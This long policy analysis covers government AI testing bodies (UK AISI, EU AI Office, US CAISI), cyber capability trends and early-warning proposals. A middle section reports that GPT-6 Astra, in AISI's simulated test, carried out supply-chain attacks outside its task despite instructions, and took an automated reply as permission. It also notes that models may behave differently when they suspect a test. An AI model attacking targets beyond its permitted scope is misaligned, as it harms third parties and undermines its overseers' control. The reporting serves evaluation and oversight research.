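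People also disagree about how much such results mean outside a test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that sceptics have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release did not cause a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the most alarming predictions, but it is less persuasive against AISI's narrower claim about weakly defended networks, because attackers also need a motive, access to a target and a way past the safeguards on the public version.

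#### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its defences.

The range simulates a company with separate networks for its offices, its administrators and its research. Models start with a connection to the network but no login details. To succeed, they have to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account for the research network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI gave them no guidance beyond this goal. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier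 ranges.

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

However, the range was easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the first stage of the attack. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work properly in the simulation, and nobody was responding to the alerts. The result is strong evidence about what the models can do once inside a hardened network, but much weaker evidence about whether they could break into one from outside.

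As Zero Energy shows, a cyber evaluation can cost far more to build than to run. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so all 12 runs would have cost roughly $2,000. One engineer working for five months at the middle of AISI's pay scale would cost about £44,000 ($58,000), and building the cyber range surely took more than one.

#### Unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra

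In September 2026, AISI measured GPT-6 Astra's propensity for behaviour like that in the July incident, in which an agent tried to insert harmful code into a real software project. AISI ran the test in a simulation where the model could not reach any live system. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

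Unclear instructions might have explained some of this behaviour, so AISI rewrote them to restrict the task to a list of local systems. Even then, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed an attack on targets on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

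These percentages don't estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the cyber filters that should block such behaviour, and the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might be more careful when it suspects a test or less careful when it believes that nobody can get hurt. The comparison between models is more informative than the 29.2%, but it could also be biased, because a newer model may be better at recognising a simulation.

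The test also depended on AISI knowing what to look for, which it had learned from its July incident. AISI acknowledged that how to find kinds of misbehaviour no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks, including, since August 2026, the power to demand access to models. But it has had much more trouble hiring. In May 2024 the European Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year later it had just over 100 experts, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. It had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 and confirmed a total of more than 140 only in June 2026, two years after the original target.

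Most of these people do not evaluate frontier models. The office has six units, some of which deal with subjects such as robotics and healthcare. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had just over 40 people in June 2026, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

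| | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff, June 2026 | About 200 | More than 140 |
| Staff closest to frontier testing | More than 100 technical staff | More than 40 in the safety unit |
| Starting funds | £100 million | €46.5 million |
| Advertised technical pay | About $87,000 to $193,000 | About $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed |
| Nationality | Potentially any, for many technical jobs | EU citizens only |
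| Power to demand access to a model | No | Yes, since August 2026 |

#### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring for the EU. Its low taxes on officials narrow the pay gap with AISI, but its rigid pay scales leave little room to raise an offer for a particular candidate. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. Friederike Grosse-Holz is among those who left AISI for the EU's safety unit.

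Hiring takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Candidates must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that the pool of European AI experts was very small and that many preferred London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

Senior posts have also stayed empty for long periods. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* reported that the office had no head in July 2024. In autumn 2025 it still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. These vacancies probably made the other problems worse, because good researchers like to know who they will work for.

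The office plans to expand. In November 2025 it wanted 53 more staff, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. In July 2026 it began looking for about 40 contract staff to join its enforcement team, but those jobs depend on the 2027 budget, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). If all 40 were additional and nobody left, the office would have around 180 people. Only some of the 40 would be technology specialists, because the call also covers lawyers, paralegals and operations staff.

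The hiring procedure has changed little for the new jobs. An applicant registers in the EU's recruitment database, submits a separate expression of interest, and may then have to sit a multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Passing doesn't guarantee a job. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to a maximum of six. Applications closed in September 2026 for jobs with start dates spread over 2027, so the new enforcement staff will start at least five months after the enforcement powers took effect.

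Procedure explains only part of this. AISI began with twice the money, is based in London, where many AI researchers already live, and does research that ambitious people want to publish. The EU office also has to enforce a long law, which appeals less to many of the same people. The EU can't easily move the office to London, but it could change its nationality rules, contract lengths and pay allowances fairly quickly.

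#### How many people it needs

The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). That is four times the size of the current safety unit, but the regulation and compliance unit also does some of this work, so the gap is smaller in practice. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued for at least 200 people across the two units.

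The EU arguably needs fewer testers than Britain. AISI has to find out much of what it wants to know for itself, whereas the AI Office can order a company to hand over its documents and fine it for leaving something out. It can then limit its own tests to cases where the documents are insufficient. But someone has to recognize those cases, and the previous year's experience with token budgets suggests that this can be difficult. A developer could truthfully report a low score from a test that stopped too early, and an official who had never run such tests might accept it.

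The AI Act also lets the office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, including members of a scientific panel that advises it. This would let the EU bring in specialists whom its hiring rules prevent it from employing as permanent staff. However, Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models even thinner than the office's own team.

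The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after AISI had published its findings on the model.

### Smaller institutes and the international network

Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have all formed institutes similar to AISI, according to The New York Times. Leung visited Australian government leaders in 2025, and their institute, among the newest, opened in 2026. That May it agreed with AISI to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings.

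Canada's institute has pooled money as well as knowledge by joining AISI, Anthropic and Amazon in the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The project began with £15 million, as Greenberg reported in *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*, and has since awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams. Pooling lets a small institute support far more research than it could alone, though its partners here include a company whose models the public evaluators test.

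Many of these governments also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The network develops common approaches to testing and documenting results. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint international exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, cyber security threats and leaks of sensitive information. A year later, members met in Seoul to continue working out best practice.

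#### What pooling saves

Software is the easiest thing to share. An institute that adopts Inspect doesn't have to build its own system for running tests, and it can more easily compare its results with those of other institutes that use it. Shared methods also save time, because an evaluator in Seoul or Canberra can avoid repeating AISI's mistakes in handling internet access.

Sharing whole tests could save even more. If ten institutes each took five months to build a range like Zero Energy, the ten similar ranges would take 50 team-months in total. Instead, one institute could build a cyber range while another worked on biology and a third on testing models in Asian languages. Dividing the work is especially attractive for tests that new models soon make obsolete.

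But a shared test is harder to keep secret, because each additional institute that holds the questions could leak them into a model's training data. A shared test also spreads its faults. If other countries had adopted Zero Energy as it stood, they would all have given the models the same unintended head start, and their matching results might have looked like independent confirmation. Some duplication is therefore worthwhile, at least for findings that would lead a government to take drastic action.

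#### What pooling cannot share

An institute with access to a model can't assume that it may share that access with other institutes. When Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos Preview in April, no other government body outside the United States received it. Governments can try to arrange shared access, and the 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes included it. Such arrangements depend heavily on politics, as shown in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

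Any institute can download open-weight models, unlike closed ones. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of one open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. AISI has also found that other recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So an institute that could test only open models would usually see a dangerous ability months after it had appeared in a closed one.

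Secret knowledge is also hard to share. Britain may be willing to tell its closest intelligence partners which steps of weapon-making a model can explain, but it is unlikely to tell every member of a scientific network. The most detailed findings about weapons will therefore probably stay with a few governments, while the rest receive a summary they can't check.

The European Commission can order a developer to change a model or withdraw it from the European market, but other countries, such as Japan and Australia, cannot use that power. Christoph suggests that regulators elsewhere could build on information from EU enforcement if it is useful outside Europe. The information would help them most if the EU published it, which may be difficult when the documents contain commercial secrets.

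A small country can therefore save a great deal by using other institutes' software, methods and published results, but it still needs some experts who can rerun a shared test, recognise when a foreign result comes from a weak test, and tell ministers what the results mean for local hospitals, banks and power companies. That might take a dozen people instead of AISI's 200, but they would need many of the same skills, and the country would have to recruit them from the same small pool.

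## What it means to detect a risk early

Lead time is the interval between when a dangerous capability is detected and when people who could misuse it gain access to it. It matters because defences are slow to build. A hospital may need months to replace software that a model can break into. A government that learns of the danger only after the model's release has no lead time, however good its tests are.

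A developer usually knows what its model can do before anyone outside does, so a government's lead time is normally shorter than the developer's. It can also end without warning, because the developer fully controls only its own release. Someone may steal the model or gain unauthorized access to a restricted version, or a competitor may release one that is about as capable.

Governments can gain lead time through evaluation, monitoring and forecasting. Evaluation measures what a particular model can do now. Monitoring continuously tracks models, capabilities and incidents as they appear, and forecasting estimates when a capability that doesn't yet exist will arrive. The same staff often do all three, but a government that neglects any of them will have gaps in what it can detect.

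### What each activity misses on its own

An evaluation covers only the version of the model the evaluator has. AISI's first results on Claude Mythos Preview were out of date within a month, because a newer checkpoint completed the simulated industrial attack that the earlier one had failed. A public evaluator that tested each model only once would have missed this, and it would learn nothing about models it couldn't access.

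Monitoring fills some of these gaps. IFP wants CAISI to keep assessing open and closed models, both American and foreign, and to use classified information about how people deploy them. But monitoring results are often hard to interpret without a controlled test. For example, after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies, the number of serious software vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI.

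Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so people may have found more flaws with Mythos Preview than with earlier models simply because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A test that gave old and new models the same budget would separate the models' ability from the effect of extra spending.

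Forecasting can give officials more time than evaluation or monitoring, since they can start preparing before the model exists. But forecasts have to be based on evaluation results, and someone has to keep monitoring new models to notice when a forecast has gone wrong. It took about three months to notice this with AISI's own estimates for hacking.

### A worked example from AISI's cyber tests

AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its self-contained hacking tasks. It timed people on more than a third of them and uses experts' estimates for the rest. From models' results on these tasks, it calculates each model's 80% time horizon at 2.5 million tokens, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fitting an exponential curve to the best models at each date gives the time horizon's doubling time in months.

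In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time for autonomous AI cyber capability was eight months. Ministers published that figure in December in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. It seems to have published the new estimate only in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so for about three months anyone planning with the public figure was using one that AISI had already replaced.

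If the length of task doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. The eight-month estimate gives a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. The 4.7-month estimate gives 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9.

Two outside estimates help show which is more plausible. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran its own hacking tests with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software engineering, a broader but related skill.

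| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth during a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 1.6 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 1.8 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 1.9 times |

If models start at 16-minute tasks, a government using the November estimate would expect them to handle 45-minute tasks a year later. At the February rate, they would handle 94-minute tasks. The gap widens for more distant thresholds. An eight-hour task is 30 times as long as a 16-minute one, so reaching it takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February rate. If the February rate is right, a defence programme timed for the November rate would be ready 16 months late.

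Delays in testing leave evaluators further behind when progress is faster. Suppose a developer grants access four months late, or the evaluator needs four months to hire someone who can run the test. At the February rate, the length of the tasks that the newest models can handle grows by a factor of about 1.8 in those four months. The evaluator would then be reporting on models that can handle tasks only a little over half as long as the newest ones can.

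The February estimate is based on few models, but no single model determines it. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or annual growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times. Even the low end of that growth range is nearly twice the annual growth implied by the November figure.

#### Two models above the trend

AISI then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI declined to announce a new, faster trend because the two results might reflect an isolated jump, and its tests were too easy to show how large the jump was.

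Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. AISI therefore could not put a reliable upper bound on either model's time horizon.

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, some of them new and harder. Most measure exploit development, or writing code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). This is good evidence that the jump was real, but it doesn't show that later models would keep up the pace.

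AISI's caution was statistically sensible, but officials would be mistaken to keep planning on the old rate until there were enough models to settle the matter. If that took six months, the frontier would advance by another factor of 2.4 even at the February rate of one doubling every 4.7 months. It would be safer to treat 4.7 months as the slow case and check it against each new model.

### How expert forecasts have fared

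Governments can also ask people what they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. In late 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

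Being years early was less serious than it sounds. A reader of the post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would have meant solving about two, and earlier models had already solved three between them. However, the Institute had previously found the same bias on three other benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

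Another forecast nearly came true months early in the spring of 2026. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

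Another group did better. At the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to predict that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median answers with the results.

| What forecasters predicted | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
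| Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

So forecasters don't always guess too low, and a government can't correct their forecasts by adding a fixed margin. But the AI Digest group's largest benchmark error was on a hacking test, where many respondents had assumed that developers would be reluctant to report high scores. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high" during 2025, which it did. That alone doesn't make the forecast wrong, but Epoch AI read the respondents' written explanations and found that they had underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

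These errors are more worrying because the respondents seemed more likely to overestimate the danger than to underestimate it. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The forecasts governments receive may be least reliable on the subjects where they most need good ones.

Forecasters also expect slower progress than the recent trend implies. The median expert in the spring survey gave even odds that METR's 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or roughly six months at the recent rate. METR's current tasks are becoming too short to measure the best models, so it may be hard to verify that a model has reached eight hours even after it happens.

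### Claude Mythos in 2026

According to IFP, by April 2026 American officials had been warned for more than a year that models were approaching the ability to carry out large cyber-attacks. The general danger was therefore no surprise, but Mythos Preview arrived months ahead of trend. Anthropic also found, using its own capability index, that progress up to Mythos Preview was between 1.9 and 4.3 times faster than before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend.

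#### Who tested it, and when

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives 24 February as the date staff first got a version of Mythos Preview for internal use. Anthropic had arranged a 24-hour safety review beforehand, its first for any model. Its testing then showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. METR and Epoch AI tested the model before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and Anthropic also gave it to government organisations that it did not name. AISI did its own pre-deployment testing and published the results on 13 April.

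The model reached some US agencies quickly and others very slowly. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had access, including the NSA, according to one source. The NSA's British counterparts said they could use the model through AISI. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that when other American agencies asked to use it, the White House budget office said it was looking into the matter.

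Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American banks, power plants and other infrastructure, did not have access to it. Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on the model's capabilities, and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA did not get full access until June, about two months after the announcement, and even then the White House had not told it clearly how to use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

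Politics probably explains some of the delay. In February, Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that stopped the military from using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. A judge blocked the designation in March, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), but the dispute was still a concern during the April talks about access. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, though Axios could not establish whether this slowed its efforts to get access.

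Meanwhile the lead time was running out. On 22 April, Reuters reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside supplier, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cyber security centre, Cal-CSIC. The report came 15 days after the announcement and 57 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. The access may have caused no harm, since unauthorised users aren't necessarily attackers. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 that spring, and Epoch AI found its hacking ability very close to that of an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic could restrict access to its own model, but not to similar capabilities in other companies' models.

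#### Why CAISI's tests had little influence

Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, and a related model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic took the new models offline for everyone.

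CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the technical details. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the order as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI was only peripherally involved, even though it is part of the department that issued the order.

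One reason is that neither officials nor developers have any legal duty to act on what CAISI finds. Another is that the dispute was mostly about things a capability test can't settle. A test might show how dangerous Mythos would be in the wrong hands, but not whether a particular customer could be trusted with it. According to the White House, the administration first threatened export controls when it learned that a foreign organisation directly linked to China's ruling party had access to the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites someone close to the company as saying that the customer was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing such a threat. Bad personal relations made the argument worse.

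CAISI may have had more influence than outsiders could see. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, and that the government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards. CAISI's findings could have shaped those safeguards. But the officials reported to have pushed for the models' return were the Treasury secretary and the chief of staff.

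#### Whether detection or response failed

In April, detection mostly worked. Anthropic recognised the danger, private and public evaluators tested the model before the announcement, and Anthropic briefed CISA, the American agency responsible for protecting infrastructure. The American response failed. There was no arrangement for getting the model to CISA quickly, and nobody had decided in advance how CISA should use it. An earlier warning would have helped only if agencies had used the extra weeks better than the weeks they had.

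Britain did more with the same information. AISI published its findings along with basic advice for organisations, and the NCSC publishes guidance for businesses that draws on AISI's work. This gave the owners of British networks protective steps they could take, though it didn't make the networks safe.

Detection still had a serious weakness, because it started with Anthropic. A company more eager to sell the model could have released it first and let governments find out afterwards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September even Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

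### Proposals for an early-warning system

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, described a very similar case in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force. In the paper's scenario, a company discovers that its new model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company reports this to a government coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA checks the claim and arranges for infrastructure operators to use the model to find their own flaws before attackers do.

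In practice, CISA heard about Mythos early but had to wait about two months to use it. By July, three months after the announcement, CISA was reportedly using the model to audit government code, as FAS had envisaged.

FAS wanted Congress to make the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the coordinator. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that officials could change. Independent researchers and government evaluators could also submit reports. FAS estimated that the office would need $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Separate groups, each led by an agency with relevant expertise, would then deal with cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI and other dangers. The president and the National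 Security Council would take over in the most severe cases.

FAS compared its initial system to a fire alarm because it would react to large, sudden jumps in ability. Continuous monitoring, which can also track gradual improvement, would come later if the evidence justified the expense. This was a reasonable way to start cheaply, but a system that detects only sudden jumps is of limited use when progress is steady and fast. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model could become about six times as capable by AISI's measure in a year without a single alarming jump.

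*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focused on what happens before and after such a report. It worked through scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model, and users get past a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the first, some of the developer's employees are worried but don't know who in government to contact. It therefore recommended regular government interviews with developers' staff and a hotline run by people who understand AI.

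They also wanted auditors inside the companies, like the inspectors who work at nuclear plants, and an emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president's advisers. Officials would write plans for particular dangers, decide which findings should trigger each plan, and test the plans in drills. This planning addresses the failure of April 2026 more directly than better tests would, because agencies would have settled who needed a dangerous model, and for what, before one existed.

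The United States has adopted parts of these proposals, mostly in voluntary form. The central proposal was FAS's call for Congress to strengthen the reporting duty in the 2023 order, but President Trump revoked that order, including the duty, in January 2025. That November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that the government still relied on voluntary information from developers. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) called for CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks, for contingency plans, and for regular exercises with companies. It also called for officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary sharing proved inadequate.

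The administration's AI Action Plan includes a centre through which banks, utilities and other operators would warn each other about AI-enabled attacks. In May 2026, IFP still listed setting it up as a job that a better-funded CAISI could help with. The centre would be useful, but operators would mostly report attacks and weaknesses they had already come across, whereas FAS had wanted capabilities reported before anyone used them to do harm. Britain's planned incident reporting law has the same limitation.

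A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law. It had reached the committee stage by the end of June 2026. Transformer argues that the bill would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but it would not require anyone to follow CAISI's advice.

The executive order of June 2026, with its voluntary 30 days of access before release, is the closest thing to an early-warning system that the United States has adopted. Thirty days could be enough to fix the most urgent flaws if the right people have the model from the first day, but in the spring CISA needed about twice that long to get access.

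## How cuts to budgets, staff and publication affect detection: the United States

CAISI would have to produce many of the warnings these proposals call for. In 2026 it lost two directors, and the White House told it to stop publishing its reports on AI models. Its budget did not fall, so a lack of money does not explain all its troubles.

A public evaluator can lose capacity in five ways. Congress can cut its appropriation, the money it may spend in a year, or hold it flat while the work grows. Staff can leave, the director's post can stay empty, and officials can forbid publication. An institute with no director can still run tests, and one that can't publish can still warn the government, but neither can do much if the people who understand the tests have left.

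### CAISI's budget and NIST's

The Trump administration has twice proposed deep cuts to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. For 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million, 28% less than Congress had provided for 2025. Congress instead provided $1,847 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requested less than half that amount for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee (2026), which drafts the House's spending bills, recommended a smaller cut.

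These totals are a poor guide to CAISI's funding. The increase for 2026 came almost entirely from $663 million for local projects that members of Congress had requested. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by 1.6%, according to NIST (2026). For 2027, the administration wants to cut NIST's work on quantum science and biotechnology by about a third each and spend more on AI.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | 2027, House committee |
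|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST in total | 1,156.9 | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 |
| NIST laboratory programmes, without local projects | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| All of NIST's work on AI | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 | |
| CAISI | | up to 10 | 27 | up to 15 |

The explanatory statement for the 2026 spending law reserves at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could lawfully have given CAISI less. NIST puts CAISI's existing budget at $11 million.

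CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer. The loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it runs out.

The $27 million request for 2027 would more than double CAISI's regular budget. Of the extra $16 million, NIST would spend $11 million on rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million on research and "the publishing of evaluations". NIST would create 34 posts, including five for evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive hacking, but expects to fill the equivalent of only 25 in the first year. The better-paid technical staff would earn $169,279, which is 13% less than the average salary IFP assumed when it estimated that a fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million. The request is much closer to the $26 million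 IFP estimated for a limited version.

Only part of the House committee's $15 million would pay for testing, because it also has to cover a new grant programme for the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location. The committee also wants NIST to write a security framework for AI systems and examine the risks of open-source models, both within 180 days. House Appropriations Committee Democrats say the committee's bill would cut funding for NIST's research, excluding local projects, by $119 million. That might make it harder for CAISI to borrow experts from the rest of NIST.

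The 2027 financial year began on 1 October 2026. On 8 November, ABC News still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, which suggests that CAISI had not yet received an increase. So its appropriation has stayed flat, supplemented by a loan, during a year in which the models it tests improved very quickly.

#### Six times or eight times

Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Both are about right because they start from different figures for CAISI's funding. AISI's £66 million was worth about $88 million in May 2026, which is 5.9 times the $15 million that includes half the loan, 8.8 times the $10 million allocation, and eight times NIST's own figure of $11 million.

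The lower ratio uses what CAISI could spend in 2026, and the higher ones use what it can count on each year. The gap may already be wider. If Britain spreads the £120 million it announced in October over three years, AISI will have about $141 million a year, more than nine times CAISI's $15 million. These ratios are only a rough guide to testing capacity, since AISI also pays for research by outside teams and CAISI can call on other AI staff at NIST.

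### Departures and the search for a director

NIST dismissed staff in 2025, but its budget tables don't show how many. The tables list 2,675 posts in its main research account in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026, a fall of 8%. Some of the lost posts may already have been empty, and some of the people who left will have resigned or retired. The number of AI posts rose from 81 to 93 over the same period, so on paper the administration protected AI from the reductions elsewhere in NIST.

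According to the tables, NIST had $51.0 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38.2 million, leaving a quarter for later years. It also filled only 67 of its 81 full-time-equivalent positions. The tables don't include a reason, and they cover all of NIST's AI work, so CAISI may well have used its whole share. But for NIST's AI programme as a whole, extra money in 2025 would not automatically have paid for extra work, because NIST first had to hire people and sign contracts with the money it already had.

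CAISI's own staff losses are harder to count, because ABC News reports departures without giving a number. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so if AISI has about 200, CAISI has fewer than 67. Transformer describes those who remain as among the strongest technical people in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. In a group this small, one resignation could remove most of what the government knows about a particular kind of test while barely changing the headcount.

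CAISI's leadership problems began in April 2026, when Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director. The White House removed him after four days. According to Transformer, this was partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) first reported that Burns would leave CAISI altogether but later withdrew that claim, so he may have stayed as a researcher.

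Chris Fall replaced him. Testing continued under Fall, and in early May CAISI announced new agreements with developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Fall resigned within months, and CAISI had no permanent director as of early November. Its acting director was Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST, an agency with well over 2,000 staff. Raman is a mechanical engineer whom the Senate confirmed in May, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

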